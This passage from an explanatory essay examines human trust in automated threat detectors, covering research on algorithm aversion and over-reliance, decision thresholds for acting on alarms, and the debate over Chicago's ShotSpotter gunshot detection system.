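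In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for skill, AI background and other differences, the researchers estimate that cadets followed 8% of incorrect recommendations and the public 18%. This is reasonable evidence that the cadets relied less on bad advice, but it does not show that their training was the reason. The groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely familiar, and the cadets in 2025.

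Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that aversion is more common than over-reliance. The rejection figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Members of the public each played five easy rounds, 45% of them with AI advice, which comes to about 1,580 advised rounds, and the analysis uses 1,592. A participant who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

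### The expectation that machines should be nearly perfect

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), citing work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, reports that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and, after a mistake, lose trust in them faster than in people. If so, one well-publicised error could harm a detector's reputation more than the same error would harm a guard's.

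*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments for the US Army in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of army terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. An automated aid also judged whether a soldier was there. When students saw the aid's verdict before answering, their error score was 0.27 where the aid was wrong and 0.13 where it was right. The researchers interpret this as evidence that students over-relied on the aid more than they under-used it. The gap shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that they relied on it too much, because anyone who uses an imperfect aid will do worse when it is wrong.

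Other students saw the aid's answer only after recording their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a small reward. Among those who had just learned that the aid had made far fewer errors than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to when the advice appeared, but the two groups also made different kinds of decisions. The first group used the aid case by case, as a screener does when a red frame appears on a bag. The second group made one choice between the machine and a person, which is closer to what voters or a city council do when they decide whether to keep a detector. A person might therefore rely on a detector's individual alarms and still vote to remove it.

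#### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of this kind of overall choice, with about 2,370 participants. People predicted either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study, and most people who saw both sets of predictions had watched it do better. Even so, people who had seen the model make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

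Seeing the model's errors reduced participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one. The resulting preference for a worse human forecaster is known as algorithm aversion.

Participants' expectations were certainly too high. In the largest study, they estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

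| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | 30 | 17 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both perform | 16 | 9 |
| Actual result | 6 | 2 |

People expected too much of both the model and the person, and seeing them perform lowered these expectations, but not to a realistic level. Disappointment that the model was imperfect does not fully explain the aversion to it, because every group still thought the model more likely than the person to make a perfect prediction. Even among participants who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

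Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer another explanation. In seven studies, they found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. A company that responds to a false alarm by saying its detector worked as designed, as Omnilert did after the Kenwood incident, may reinforce that belief. Explaining why a detector fails can instead lead people to trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a later set of experiments by Dzindolet's group, students who saw an aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable one unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason also increased trust when the aid did not deserve it.

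#### How far the finding extends

Algorithm aversion is less robust than its fame suggests. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their airline study with more than 1,000 people because earlier versions had produced weaker results. The effect held up in the repeat, but in the smaller airline study it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human (p = 0.11).

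Later research does not support the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person. They point out that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, but it concerns how people respond after seeing one make a mistake. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion varies with context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

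Another analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. If that is right, the public could welcome software that searches X-ray images but object to equally accurate software that picks out a suspicious person.

Forecasting experiments also leave out a central feature of threat detection: one person often decides whether to act on an alarm, and someone else suffers if it is false. In the experiments, a participant who chose the worse forecaster reduced only their own bonus, by less than a dollar on average.

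### When the costs fall on different people

The response threshold, c / (c + L), depends on whose costs go into it. Suppose an operator counts the harm of a false alarm (c) as 1, since it means a few minutes of extra work, and the harm of ignoring a real threat (L) as 999. The threshold is

1 / (1 + 999) = 0.1%

The person stopped agrees about how bad a missed threat would be, but counts the harm of a false alarm as 10, because it means being searched in public and perhaps handcuffed. That person's threshold is

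10 / (10 + 999) ≈ 1%

Suppose an alarm has a 0.5% chance of being real, and both people know it. For the operator, acting has an expected loss of about 1 (0.995 × 1) and ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of about 5 (0.005 × 999), so the operator should want to act. For the person stopped, the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is still about 5, but the expected loss from acting is about 10, so that person should want to be left alone. Both understand the detector, so telling them more about its accuracy cannot resolve their disagreement.

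Both people would favour the same response if a second check on this particular alarm raised the probability above 1% or lowered it below 0.1%. A gentler response could also help them agree. If officers asked a short question instead of drawing guns, the person stopped might count the harm as 2, which would lower that person's threshold to about 0.2%, below the alarm's 0.5% probability.

Thresholds also vary within the public. Someone who lives where shootings are common may consider a missed threat ten times worse than the operator does. If that resident also considers a false alarm ten times worse, their threshold is again 0.1%. People on the same street can therefore disagree about a detector as strongly as residents and police do.

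### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago's dispute over ShotSpotter involved all of these differences. ShotSpotter detects bangs with networks of outdoor microphones and locates each bang by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. Software and then company staff judge whether the sound was gunfire before the police receive an alert. Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts, mainly on the South and West Sides.

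The company advertised an accuracy of 97%. In August 2021, the city's Office of Inspector General published very different figures for January 2020 to May 2021.

| Outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Probable gunshots to which police responded | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded an outcome | 41,830 | 83% |
| Police recorded evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Linked directly to at least one investigatory stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |

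Neither the company's 97% nor the inspector general's 9% measures positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts caused by gunfire. The company relied on customers to report errors, so an alert counted as correct if police found nothing and did not complain. The inspector general counted only alerts where police found evidence, but someone can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive without dropping a cartridge case. The true share probably lies between the two figures, which are far enough apart that supporters and critics can each cite an official-sounding number for their side.

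Even a 9% chance of finding a gun crime may be enough to justify sending a patrol car. If one alert in 11 leads police to a gun crime, responding is worthwhile as long as ignoring a gun crime is more than about ten times as bad as a wasted trip. Stopping someone near the scene needs stronger evidence, because the chance that a particular passer-by fired the gun is much lower than the chance that somebody did.

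#### Past alerts as a reason to stop someone

The inspector general also searched officers' written reports and found another 1,366 stops that might be connected to ShotSpotter but did not match a specific alert. In a sample of these stops, at least some officers had used an area's history of frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down.

This gives the detector more influence than its accuracy on any one alert justifies. A history of alerts may be fair evidence that people fire guns in a neighbourhood, but it is almost no evidence about the person walking through it. The history also depends on where the city put the microphones, since a district without them has no alerts however much shooting happens there. Residents of a covered district therefore face a risk of being stopped that no count of false alarms includes. The inspector general's review does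 not show how common such stops were, because it examined only a sample.

#### The end of the contract

Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract, and in February 2024 he announced that the city would not renew it. The police superintendent, Larry Snelling, wanted to keep the system, arguing that it brought officers to shooting victims nobody had reported. Most of the city council agreed with him. Members voted 34 to 14 in May for a measure meant to give the council a say before the system's removal, and 33 to 14 in September to let the superintendent keep it. The city still switched it off on 22 September.

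Residents disagreed about ShotSpotter. Campaigners said its alerts were unreliable and sent officers into Black and Latino neighbourhoods tense and expecting gunfire. They often cited Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot dead in March 2021 after a ShotSpotter alert. Other residents of the same areas feared that without the system, people would bleed to death before anyone called for help. We can't tell from the campaigns or the council votes how many residents held each view.

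What each group stood to lose explains this split better than algorithm aversion does. The police would take the blame for a victim nobody found, while the people officers confronted bore most of the risk of the response. Police officers had seen far more unconfirmed alerts than anyone else, yet their superintendent still supported the system. In the Toledo case, prosecutors said the gunfire was real, so the alert appears to have been correct, and a more accurate detector would have sent the officers there too. This explanation remains an interpretation, since nobody appears to have asked each group how it weighed the two kinds of error.

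#### Newer evaluations

Studies since 2021 could change how people weigh those costs. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares compared Chicago's police districts as the system spread. They found that once a district had the system, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to emergency calls, and officers reached the scene nearly two minutes later. A wasted trip therefore takes up an officer's time and also keeps someone else waiting for help. An operator who had set c at 1 might reasonably raise it after learning this.

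Eric Piza and colleagues evaluated the technology in Chicago and Kansas City for the US Department of Justice and found that it helped police collect more evidence but did not reduce gun violence. This weakens the claim that the technology deters shootings. It does not rule out the benefit Snelling described, because a system could save a few victims by bringing help sooner without changing how many people are shot.

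New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed shootings after only 8–20% of ShotSpotter alerts in the months sampled. Chicago's share was similar, at 9%, so the low rate was not peculiar to one police force. New York kept the system and Chicago did not, because they reached opposite decisions about whether alerts led to confirmed shootings often enough.
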